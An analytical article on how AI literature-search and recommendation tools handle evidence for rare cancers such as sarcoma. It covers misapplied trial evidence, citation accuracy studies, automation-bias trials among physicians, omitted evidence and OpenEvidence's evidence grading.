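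Earlier treatment can rule out a drug that the evidence supports. Doxorubicin can damage the heart, and the risk rises with the total dose, so doctors set a lifetime limit. A patient who has reached that limit can't safely have more, even though sound trials show that the drug shrinks sarcomas. Earlier drugs may also affect how well the next one works. In a thyroid cancer trial that Lefkovits and colleagues include, vemurafenib held the disease back for a median of 18.2 months in patients who had not yet taken a drug against VEGF, a signal that helps tumours grow blood vessels, and 8.9 months in those who had. The earlier drug may not be the cause of the difference, because patients who have already had more treatment often have more advanced disease.

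The FDA's 2022 approval of dabrafenib and trametinib covered children from the age of six, including those with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, but there was no recommended dose for anyone under 26 kg. A six-year-old weighing 20 kg was therefore old enough for the drugs but too light for a standard dose. Other illnesses are also easy to overlook because trials often exclude people who have them. In *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015) excluded anyone with a severely prolonged QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms. Vemurafenib lengthened the interval by an average of 12.5 milliseconds, but their results can't show how risky the drug would be for a sarcoma patient with that heart problem.

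A drug that suits a patient may be unavailable where she lives. *Application of comprehensive molecular genetic profiling in precision cancer medicine, Hungarian experiences* describes a centre that tested the tumours of 163 patients, most of whom had advanced disease, a rare cancer or a cancer of unknown origin. Of the 163, 74 had a clinically relevant alteration, but for 40 of these 74, Hungary had not approved the matching drug for their type of cancer. Only 24 of the 163 received a targeted drug.

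The trial may also have measured something other than the outcome the patient hopes for. In one study from the review by Lefkovits and colleagues, dabrafenib and trametinib shrank 33% of high-grade (fast-growing) gliomas, but median progression-free survival was only 3.8 months. A tool that gives the 33% figure reports the study correctly, but the figure doesn't show that patients lived longer.

### ChatGPT and 138 sarcoma patients

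Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, tested how well ChatGPT-4o matches treatments to real sarcoma patients. They gave the model the registration letter for each of 138 soft tissue sarcoma cases that went before the tumour board in Tübingen, Germany, in 2024. They asked it to extract the main facts, such as subtype, genetic alterations, earlier treatment and other illnesses, and then recommend treatment in line with Germany's S3 guideline. Two sarcoma experts scored each answer against the board's recommendation.

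| What the experts scored | Cases | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and scans | 129 | 65.9% | 5.4% |
| Types of treatment | 138 | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Order and timing | 138 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Chemotherapy drugs | 64 | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Use of the patient's history | 138 | 85.5% | 2.9% |

The model did best at taking the patient's history into account, but it still got the order or timing of treatment wrong for 32 patients and the chemotherapy wrong for 18 of the 64 who needed it. An oncologist therefore can't assume that a recommended drug is suitable just because the answer mentions her patient's earlier treatment.

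Some of these answers may have been acceptable, because the standard was one board's decision and sarcoma centres often disagree about the same case. The study also tested an older model and didn't check citations. It is still useful evidence on misapplication because the experts scored whether the advice suited a particular patient.

The experts also looked for made-up facts and plausible but false statements, and found them in four answers. In one, the model named a translocation (an exchange of material between chromosomes), although the letter documented amplification (extra copies) of the gene MDM2. These alterations can indicate different diseases, since MDM2 amplification is typical of dedifferentiated liposarcoma, while myxoid liposarcoma usually has a translocation involving the gene DDIT3. The prompt mentioned both alterations as examples of what to extract, which may have contributed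 to the error.

Another answer recommended adjuvant radiotherapy, which is given after surgery, as if the patient had already had an operation. The patient's treatment was neoadjuvant, meaning that it comes before surgery. A third answer misinterpreted tumour markers (substances that some cancers release into the blood) that doctors had measured because of an earlier rectal cancer. The fourth recommended a PET-CT scan that the guideline does not support.

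Dehdab and colleagues entered all the letters one after another in a single chat, so details from one patient could have carried over into the answer for the next. A hospital could avoid this by starting a new chat for each patient.

### How a wrong fact misdirects a sound source

Treatment recommendations are conditional. For example, a guideline may advise radiotherapy if surgeons have removed a large, high-grade sarcoma. Only the patient's record, not the guideline, can show whether surgeons have removed the tumour. If an AI tool gets that fact wrong, it can cite the right page, quote it accurately and still recommend the wrong treatment.

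The error can also affect the search. If a tool mistakes an MDM2 amplification for a DDIT3 translocation before it searches, it will look for studies of myxoid liposarcoma. It may find excellent ones, including studies of radiotherapy before surgery, which Dehdab and colleagues expected in their scoring for a large tumour of that type. Every citation would then support the answer but concern the wrong disease, and a better search engine would only find more such papers.

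Small error rates add up when a recommendation depends on many facts. Suppose it depends on ten facts from the patient's record, and a model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one recommendation in five relies on at least one wrong fact. Many of these errors won't affect the treatment, but the oncologist can't tell which ones do unless she sees the facts the model used. A tool could list them above its recommendation, and she could check them against the record in a minute or two.

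Missing facts about the patient cause similar problems. If the tool doesn't prompt the oncologist for heart function or genetic test results, its answer will depend on assumptions about both.

### Borrowing evidence from another cancer

Very rare cancers often have no clinical trials of their own, so doctors rely on evidence from other diseases. They commonly justify this by pointing to a shared mutation, reasoning that if the same mutation drives two tumours, a drug that blocks its effects should work in both.

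A drug that works against a mutation in one cancer may not work against the same mutation in another. The V600E mutation permanently switches on BRAF, a protein that passes on growth signals inside the cell. In a melanoma trial described in *Novel Drugs and Combination Therapies for the Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma*, 53% of 132 patients responded to vemurafenib (95% confidence interval 44% to 62%). Some colorectal cancers have the same mutation, and the drug had stopped colorectal cancer cells from growing in the laboratory. But when Kopetz and colleagues gave it to 21 patients with colorectal cancer, only one responded (5%, interval 1% to 24%). Hyman and colleagues saw no responses in ten patients with colorectal cancer.

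Ten of Kopetz and colleagues' 21 patients had some tumor shrinkage on their first scan, but median progression-free survival was only 2.1 months. Too low a dose is unlikely to explain this, because blood levels of the drug were similar to those in patients with melanoma. Fifteen patients had at least one severe side effect.

The likely reason for the failure is feedback through EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface. According to *Agnostic Administration of Targeted Anticancer Drugs*, when a drug blocks BRAF, colorectal cancer cells restart the growth signal through EGFR, which is abundant in them but not in melanoma cells. Adding cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR, was an obvious remedy, but only one of 26 patients responded to vemurafenib with cetuximab in Hyman and colleagues' trial, perhaps because many had already taken drugs of that kind. The response rate was higher, at 34%, for cetuximab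 with another BRAF drug, encorafenib, in a retrospective study that Lefkovits and colleagues include. Researchers could use the mechanism to choose combinations, but they needed trials to find out which ones worked.

Borrowing evidence from other cancers has also succeeded. The FDA based its approval of dabrafenib and trametinib partly on 131 adults with 24 types of tumour, of whom 54 (41%) responded. There were between five and six patients per type on average, so for many rare tumours the approval depends heavily on results in other cancers. The approval is limited to patients whose disease has grown despite earlier treatment and who have no satisfactory alternative, and it excludes colorectal cancer because of its known resistance.

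The Drug Rediscovery Protocol, a Dutch trial that gives patients drugs outside their approved uses, has had mixed results. *Molecular profiling for precision cancer therapies* describes its group of patients with microsatellite-unstable tumours, which have a fault in DNA repair. The immunotherapy drug nivolumab worked well enough across these cancers for the Dutch regulator to approve its use. Patients in another group, who had colorectal cancers chosen for their number of mutations, benefited little, and the investigators closed that group.

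A shared mutation is a good reason to consider a drug but rarely enough to recommend it. The case is much stronger if the drug has worked in several unrelated cancers, the patient has the exact alteration that the trials required, and there is no known resistance in the patient's type of tumour. Good results in a closely related cancer also help. Before the trials in colorectal cancer, the case for using vemurafenib there depended on results from melanoma and laboratory cells.

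Statisticians also borrow between cancers when each group in a trial is very small. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* uses Hyman and colleagues' trial as its motivating example. In the five named groups that took vemurafenib alone, 17 of 58 assessed patients responded, or 29.3%. Suppose a statistician counts this average as ten extra patients in each group. The estimate for colorectal cancer then rises from zero to

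(0 + 10 × 0.293) ÷ (10 + 10) ≈ 15%

even though none of the ten real patients responded. More careful methods borrow less when a group looks different from the rest, but with seven or ten patients it is hard to tell a real difference from chance.

### Recommendations from nearly 21,000 trials

The system that Tang and colleagues demonstrated on melanoma borrows evidence from other cancers on a much larger scale, drawing on 20,769 trials of 5,315 drugs in 78 types of cancer. It works much like a website that recommends films. If two viewers have liked many of the same films, the website offers each one films that the other enjoyed. Here the viewers are cancers and the films are drugs, and the system predicts a score for each drug that nobody has yet tried in a given cancer.

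A trial's score starts at its phase number, from 1 to 4. It loses one point if investigators stopped the trial early or if the trial finished without a promising result, and half a point if the result is unknown. Trials from before 2020 also lose 0.05 points for each year of age.

Under these rules, a failed phase III trial can score as well as a successful phase II trial. Olaratumab's failed phase III trial in sarcoma would start at 3 and lose a point, leaving 2. Its promising phase II trial would start at 2 and then be marked down for its age. The system would therefore rate the phase III trial, which ended olaratumab's use, higher.

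When Tang and colleagues tested the system on scores they had held back, its predictions were typically off by about half a phase. This test measures how well the system predicts the scores, which depend mainly on how far a drug has progressed through trials, not on how long patients live. The system's top suggestion for melanoma came from a trial of lower starting doses for five cancer drugs in older patients with carcinoma. Tang and colleagues cite other research suggesting that these drugs could be useful in melanoma, but a trial about dosing can't show that any of them works against it.

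The scores also don't account for a patient's mutations or earlier treatment, although Tang and colleagues note that one of their three methods could include mutations. Without mutation data, the system can't distinguish melanomas with BRAF V600E from those without it. The system could help researchers choose drugs to study, but an oncologist would need much more evidence before giving one to a patient.

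### Three responses in five patients

Even evidence from the right disease can mislead if it comes from only a few patients. Suppose a drug shrank the tumours of three out of five people with a rare sarcoma. A tool can correctly report a response rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be much lower or higher.

The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the true response rate, *p*, at which three or more responses in five patients would occur only 2.5% of the time:

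10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

The solution is about 0.147. At the upper end, three or fewer responses would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025

The interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%, so the drug might help anywhere from about one patient in seven to nearly all of them. Investigators would need around 92 patients to narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%.

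Response rates from small published trials can mislead. In Hyman and colleagues' trial of vemurafenib, two of the seven patients with anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and aggressive disease, responded. That is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 71%. A tool that gives the percentage should also give the number of patients, so that doctors can see how small the sample was.

### The failures nobody publishes

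The confidence interval allows for chance, but it is valid only if the five patients are typical. Patients in case reports often aren't, because doctors rarely write up treatments that failed.

Suppose a drug helps 20% of patients, and doctors publish 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Out of 100 patients, 20 improve and 18 of them appear in journals. The other 80 do not improve, and 8 of them appear. The published success rate is

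18 ÷ (18 + 8) ≈ 69%

which is more than three times the true rate. The publication rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most rare cancers. If doctors published 30% of the failures instead of 10%, the literature would show 18 ÷ (18 + 24) ≈ 43%.

Finding more reports does not remove this bias. With 1,000 patients instead of 100, the literature would contain 260 reports and still show 69% success, but with a much narrower confidence interval. A tool that found every published case would therefore give a more precise estimate that was just as biased.

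*BRAF Inhibitors for BRAF V600E Mutant Colorectal Cancers* describes a 59-year-old man with colorectal cancer who had a "remarkable response" to vemurafenib after chemotherapy. His tumour became resistant after about six months, and he died 20 months after diagnosis. The report compares his survival with an expected 4.7 months, but Kopetz and colleagues put the median at about 12 months for patients with this mutation. It also concludes that BRAF drugs offer a chance of a cure. If a search returned this report without the vemurafenib trial in which one patient in 21 responded, even an accurate summary of the report would be very misleading.

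For some subtypes, the only evidence is case reports. A tool should still show them, but it should not calculate a success rate from them, however many it finds. Lefkovits and colleagues excluded case reports and trials of fewer than five patients from their review, which avoided much of the bias but also removed some of the only evidence on the rarest tumours.

### When there is no direct evidence

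If doctors used only evidence from patients exactly like their own, they would often have nothing to offer people with rare cancers. The oncologist still has to choose between another drug, a trial, and care that focuses on symptoms, and declining to extrapolate from other patients can deny someone a drug that would have worked.

In *Off-target drug repurposing for rare and ultra-rare cancers*, Premaratne and Ameratunga (2026) go further than borrowing drugs through a shared mutation. They point out that rare cancers often lack the mutations for which drugs already exist, and argue that doctors could use the effects many cancer drugs have on proteins other than their intended target. They acknowledge that this approach is less established. It may be worth testing, but it would require a longer chain of inference than the one that failed in colorectal cancer.

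Extrapolation is more useful when somebody records the results. The Drug Rediscovery Protocol accepts patients who have no standard treatment left and whose tumour has an alteration that matches an available drug. It counts a patient as benefiting if the tumour shrinks, or stays stable for at least 16 weeks (Haj Mohammad, Timmer and colleagues, 2024, *The evolution of precision oncology*). By November 2023 it had enrolled more than 1,500 patients (*Celebrating Ulrik Ringborg*). Because the investigators count the failures too, their results avoid much of the bias in case reports.

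*Challenges and Obstacles in Applying Therapeutical Indications Formulated in Molecular Tumor Boards* describes a trial protocol in which each group starts with eight patients and continues if at least one benefits. A drug that helps 30% of patients has about a 94% chance of passing this stage, while one that helps 5% has a 34% chance. If the group continues, the investigators treat more patients before deciding whether the drug is worth pursuing. Drug companies supply the drugs free during the early stages, which also makes them easier to get. For a patient who qualifies, joining such a trial is usually better than taking the same drug outside one, because the result can help other patients.

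It is reasonable to require a tool to state its inferences and show where they are weak, but not to have direct evidence for every recommendation in a rare cancer. For the oncologist's patient, a good answer would first state that the search found no trial of vemurafenib in clear-cell sarcoma after an anthracycline. It could then mention the one patient with clear-cell sarcoma who responded in Hyman and colleagues' trial, and explain that the result applies only to tumours with a BRAF V600 mutation. It should add that the drug failed in colorectal cancers with that mutation and often has severe side effects. The oncologist would then know to check whether her patient's tumour has the mutation before considering the drug.

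## Errors a doctor cannot easily check

Defenders of AI literature search often point out that a doctor reads the answer before anything happens to the patient. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* recommends tools that cite their sources and makes the physician responsible for vetting those sources. OpenEvidence (2026) claims in a press release that it grades evidence openly so that every clinician can judge it. American rules on medical software also depend partly on whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

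An oncologist can catch a mistake by checking the tool's sources only if the tool shows them, she opens them, she is able to judge them, and she notices when an important one is missing. Literature-search tools nearly always show their sources, but the other three conditions depend on her. A missing paper is the hardest thing to notice because nothing on the screen shows that it was left out.

### What a citation can show

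Suppose an AI tool recommends olaratumab for a sarcoma today and cites only the phase 2 trial, in which patients who got the drug lived much longer. The tool describes that trial correctly, but its recommendation is wrong because it leaves out ANNOUNCE, the larger trial that found no benefit.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The olaratumab answer is also incomplete, which is a fault in the whole answer rather than in any one citation.

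| Property | In the olaratumab answer | How a doctor could find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes, the trial is in PubMed | Click on the link |
| It supports the sentence | Yes, median survival was 26.5 months against 14.7 | Read the abstract, or sometimes the full paper |
| It is good evidence | Only partly: 133 patients and a loose threshold for success | Appraise the trial's methods |
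| The answer includes all the important evidence | No, ANNOUNCE is missing | Run a separate search |

A doctor can click on a citation's link to confirm that the trial exists. If she reads the linked page, she may also confirm that the trial supports the sentence citing it, unless the number she needs is behind a paywall. She could check every citation in the answer this way, find no errors, and still not learn about the ANNOUNCE trial, which the answer doesn't cite.

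### Real sources that don't support the claim

Tools that search before they write have largely solved the problem of invented references. Lotan and colleagues found no fabricated references from OpenEvidence, but they found attribution errors in three abstracts. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* examined advice on surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o and 4 of 39 from DeepSeek. However, more than half of the citations from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were vague mentions of guidelines rather than inventions.

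Newer versions of general chatbots are still unreliable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's citations had fully correct details, and calls this an upper bound because the study did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, only 11 of 45 references fully matched PubMed's records, and the researchers could not verify another 15 at all. That study examined a single output, so these proportions are rough.

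When asked about a rare disease, an AI model may cite a real paper that has nothing to do with the patient. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, gave language models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases, without a search tool, and told three of the models to cite a PubMed number for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but only 15.3% of the 577 different numbers it produced belonged to papers on nerve and muscle disease. Another 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 5.9% didn't exist. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a made-up number of the right length usually belongs to some paper. A doctor who checks only that the link works would accept nearly all of these references.

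SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of whether cited sources contain the claims attached to them. Ahmed and colleagues summarise it as finding 50–90% of responses unsupported by their sources, which sounds worse than the test implies. *When fluency outpaces provenance* says more carefully that valid links did not ensure *fully* supported answers, even for models with retrieval. An answer with ten good citations and one bad one isn't fully supported, so the failure rate can be much lower for individual claims than for whole answers.

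Tools built for rare diseases can do better, but their figures need careful reading. Ahmed and colleagues built one that stores each fact with the PubMed number of its source, and every number it cited was real and in the right field. They report 99% agreement between claims and sources in an audit of 200 claims, but that figure includes every claim that the cited abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims, and most of the others cited an abstract on the right topic that didn't contain the claim. The full papers may contain some of the missing support. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the answers and checked them.

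Ahmed and colleagues also describe DeepRare, a diagnostic agent for rare diseases. Physicians rated its references 95.4% accurate, but its developers list invented web links and citations taken from the wrong diagnosis as recurring failures.

People also find it hard to judge whether a citation supports a claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators with biomedical training to rate, on a five-point scale, how far each of 100 abstracts supported its paired claim. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Their first ratings matched the consensus for only 54, 57 and 69 of the claims. Even with three categories (supports, neutral, contradicts), they matched it for only 73 to 78. The oncologist would make the same kind of judgement alone, usually in less time. Jin and colleagues also found misattributed citations in clinical guidelines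 written by people, so the problem predates AI.

### Fifteen claims and a few minutes

A low error rate per claim can still put mistakes in many answers. Suppose an answer makes 15 claims, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 37%

This is close to what Kim and colleagues measured for GPT-4o with retrieval, where about 38% of answers contained a factual error. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, and the chance rises to 53% for an answer with 25 claims. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o and hallucinated at a similar rate, so a doctor may have more errors to find in a newer model's answers even when the model is no less accurate.

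If each claim takes two minutes to check, the whole answer takes half an hour. Ahmed and colleagues estimate two to five minutes just to identify the paper behind a vague reference such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which brings up over 600 results in PubMed. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking AI answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one set of reviews and 15 to 60 minutes in another.

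An oncologist between patients might have six minutes, enough to check three claims. If she picks them at random, the chance of an error among the other twelve is still 31%. She would do better to check the claims she intends to act on, such as the drug, the dose and the kind of patient in the trial. Errors also tend to cluster, because one misread paper can make several sentences wrong. When they do, fewer answers contain an error than the formula would give, but the flawed answers contain more errors each.

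Little evidence suggests that doctors check AI answers systematically. American and Dutch doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they judged answers by gut feeling and their own knowledge, reread them, or asked the model further questions. Some also looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. Interviews can't measure how often doctors open a source, but AI companies could find out from their logs.

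A primary care doctor who has treated high blood pressure hundreds of times can reasonably use gut feeling to check advice about it. Gut feeling is much less useful to an oncologist with her first case of clear-cell sarcoma, and doctors often ask these tools questions outside their specialty.

### Advice with deliberate errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately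 put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group that saw unaltered advice.

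These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where the share of correct first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points lower in the group given bad advice, at roughly 62%. The trained physicians therefore seem to have resisted the bad advice more often than not, which gives some support to the idea that doctors catch errors, but they failed too often to be a reliable safeguard.

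The trial's written cases were about diagnosis, not drug choice, and no group worked without AI, so it can't show whether the advice was helpful overall. Half of the cases in the flawed group contained an error, a rate that should have made an alert physician suspicious. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44. Deliberate errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes naturally.

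No comparable trial with oncologists seems to have been published. Specialists would probably do better in their own field. Members of the Mainz tumour board often spotted dangerous information in the models' answers, but they had already made their own recommendation.

Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians, in which doctors with AI help often left out valuable recommendations the model had made. When they used the AI, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, so few can have questioned it at length. Wu and colleagues also warn that higher accuracy can increase automation bias. For example, an oncologist who has found twenty answers correct has less reason to check the next one.

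### Evidence left out of the answer

For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues collected 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and physicians wrote 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by benefit and harm. Following an AI system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In over 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something a doctor should have done.

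These missing tests and treatments are hard to notice for the same reason as missing papers. A doctor can look up a drug that the answer recommends, but she will only notice that a test is missing if she thinks of it herself. The four clinical tools with retrieval did best, so searching appears to help, although the study doesn't separate its effect from other differences between the systems.

The most relevant evidence on papers that AI searches miss concerns peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked two AI systems with deep-research modes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, to search the web and propose an update to the 2021 edition of a German-language guideline. They did this in August 2025, while the experts' own revision was still confidential. That revision came out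 in October.

| Knauer and colleagues | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Of the experts' 30 important changes: fully predicted | 11 | 10 |
| Partly predicted | 2 | 2 |
| Missed | 17 | 18 |
| Different sources cited | 26 | 62 |
| Of the 26 publications new to the guideline: cited | 3 | 1 |

Gemini's list of 62 sources would look thorough to most readers, but it included only one of the 26 publications that the experts had added. The systems found some of the most important new evidence, including long-term results from a major trial of first treatment, but they missed every change to radiotherapy and nearly every change to tests and staging. A doctor could have checked every source in either draft without learning that radiotherapy advice was about to change.

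The comparison is somewhat harsh, because predicting a committee's decisions is harder than answering one question, and a draft could report a trial correctly while citing a different publication about it. About a fifth of each system's sources were news reports, some of which may have covered the same research. Both models also date from 2025, and newer ones may search better. Still, this is one of the few tests that compare an AI search on a rare cancer with work the experts had done separately.

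Knauer and colleagues checked the trial results that o4-mini-high quoted in its draft and found that 11 of 13 were right in the first half, but only 5 of 13 in the second. A doctor who checked only the opening paragraphs would have thought the draft much more accurate than it was. The model also made up 12 studies, although it had access to the web.

Doctors' ratings of completeness aren't a good substitute for a separate search. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions. They rated 88% of the answers highly for accuracy, but only 73% highly for comprehensiveness. They could recognise gaps because they knew the conditions well, but a clinician who has never treated a disease may mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

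A doctor also cannot tell how recent OpenEvidence's material is. According to a library guide from Quinnipiac University, outsiders don't know when the tool adds new data.

OpenEvidence claims that a physician can tell within a handful of queries whether an AI meets the standard of medicine. Suppose a tool leaves out an important paper in 10% of its answers. A doctor who tries five questions has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of getting five complete answers, so she would probably see nothing wrong. Even if an answer were incomplete, she would find out only by searching the literature herself.

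### Making an answer easier to check

A quotation is probably the most useful aid. If a tool shows the sentence or table row behind each claim, the oncologist can compare the two in seconds instead of searching the paper. Developers can also split an answer into single facts and trace each one to a passage, an approach that *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* develops. The oncologist still needs judgement, because a genuine source can be irrelevant, insufficient or overstated, as *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* warns. For example, "Two of seven patients responded" means little unless the quotation also includes which disease they had.

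A second AI model could do some of the checking. Knauer and colleagues found that leading models were up to 99.2% accurate at extracting facts such as patient numbers and results from individual, well-known trials. Deciding whether an abstract supports a claim is harder. The large models that Jin and colleagues tested on this averaged 72% to 74%, although some of the labels used to score them were doubtful. A checking model also needs access to the sources. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, language models acting as judges accepted bad citations because they had nothing to check them against.

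Some tools display a reasoning trace, an account of the steps that led to the answer. The trace can be useful if it lists the searches the tool ran and the papers it rejected. For example, an oncologist who knows that clear-cell sarcoma used to be called "malignant melanoma of soft parts" can spot a likely gap if the tool searched for the current name but never the old one. An explanation of why the tool chose a drug is less reliable, because a language model generates it the same way it generates the answer and can justify a wrong choice as fluently as a right one.

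A statement of uncertainty can help a doctor decide what to check in the few minutes she has. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Its design resembled that of Qazi and colleagues' trial, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

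That is an encouraging result for an aid that takes the doctor almost no time, although the trial can't show which part of the aid worked. The result may not hold for rare cancers. Three models can expose a planted error because at least one of them is likely to give the right answer. For clear-cell sarcoma, all three may have been trained on the same few papers and lack the same information, so the light could be green for a wrong answer.

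### EvidenceGrade and weak evidence

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the published evidence behind an answer. It builds on GRADE, the method that Cochrane and many guideline bodies use to judge the certainty of evidence. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, leaving out simple definitions and requests for summaries. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. News accounts differ on what receives the letter grade. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a grade for each paper, while Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes a final grade for the answer.

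Fierce Healthcare gives these definitions:

| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews, well-run prospective registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limits, such as modest numbers or indirect outcomes |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limits |
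| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory data or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

For a common cancer, the letter grade could be very helpful. It shows a doctor a difference between an option graded A and one graded C that the doctor would not see from two equally fluent paragraphs.

Most options for the oncologist's patient would probably get a D. The series of 11 patients with clear-cell sarcoma gets the same grade as an experiment on tumour cells in a dish, although the oncologist would give the series much more weight. The scale could even mislead her. If an expert writes a narrative review that recommends a drug based on those 11 patients, the review fits the definition of a C, one grade above the evidence it relies on.

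The wording of grade A is also ambiguous, because the published definitions don't make clear whether the software adjusts "best achievable" for how rare a disease is. If it does, a good registry of chordoma patients might earn an A, although it provides much weaker evidence about which drug works than the randomised trials behind an A in breast cancer. If it doesn't, hardly any answer about chordoma will ever get an A.

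A D grade still has some value. A doctor who sees it knows that a confident paragraph rests on very little evidence, so she has good reason to call a reference centre and to be frank with the patient about how little doctors know. But if nearly every answer about a disease gets a D, the grade can't help her choose between treatments, and she may stop looking at it. For rare cancers, a tool should show beside the grade how many patients had this subtype, how many responded, what treatment they had received before, and whether anyone chose them in advance. She would learn more from a note such as "Eleven patients, reviewed after treatment, 2011" than from the letter alone.

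A doctor cannot tell from the grades of the cited papers what the search missed. The phase 2 trial of olaratumab would probably get a B because it was randomised but had a modest number of patients. It would get the same grade in an answer that left out ANNOUNCE, the later phase 3 trial that found no survival benefit.

The accuracy of the grades is also unclear. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that nobody can apply the method mechanically and that two assessors may reasonably reach different conclusions. OpenEvidence consulted experts in evidence synthesis when it adapted the method, but iatroX's *Does Explaining Evidence Help Doctors Learn?* points out that no public evaluation shows how closely the automatic grades match expert appraisal. iatroX sells a competing tool, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but OpenEvidence could easily answer it by publishing a comparison.

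### Doctors miss evidence without AI too

Supporters of these tools can reply that this holds AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. An oncologist searching PubMed alone might find only one of the four relevant papers, or give up after ten minutes and choose a drug she knows from other sarcomas. She would miss more than the tool does, and nobody would check her citations.

The randomised part of the NOHARM study supports this reply. Each physician worked through six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians did better with access to AI than without it, but still scored below leading models used alone. An imperfect AI tool appears to be better than none for a generalist waiting for a specialist's advice.

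Even if AI assistance improves decisions on average, doctors may not catch the remaining errors, which can be harder to see. A fluent answer may also make an oncologist less likely to call a reference centre. The NOHARM study can't show whether this happens, because its cases covered ten specialties rather than rare cancers, and physicians wrote plans for past cases.

A trial with general oncologists could settle much of this. Specialists and librarians would first search the literature thoroughly for a set of real rare-cancer cases and agree on the evidence that a sound decision in each must consider. The oncologists would then work through the cases in random order under the same time limit, using their usual resources for some and adding an AI tool for others. In some of the AI cases, the researchers would remove a key paper from the tool's index to see whether anyone noticed. Specialists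 who didn't know which plans had involved AI would judge how harmful each plan was, and the researchers would count the missed evidence and the referrals.

Such a trial need not be large. Suppose oncologists miss key evidence in 40% of cases without the tool and 25% with it. With the usual 5% error risk and 80% power, the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

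or about 300 in total, plus some more because each doctor would handle several. The physicians in the NOHARM study completed 606.

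## Testing the tools when experts disagree on the answer

Researchers usually test an AI tool's treatment advice by comparing it with the advice of specialists, but sarcoma specialists often disagree with each other. In the sarcoma ring trial, 20 certified centres in Germany and one in Austria each recommended a treatment for the same five patients, whose sarcomas had not spread. The share of centres that chose the most common plan ranged from 9.5% to 61.9%, depending on the case, with a median of 33.3%.

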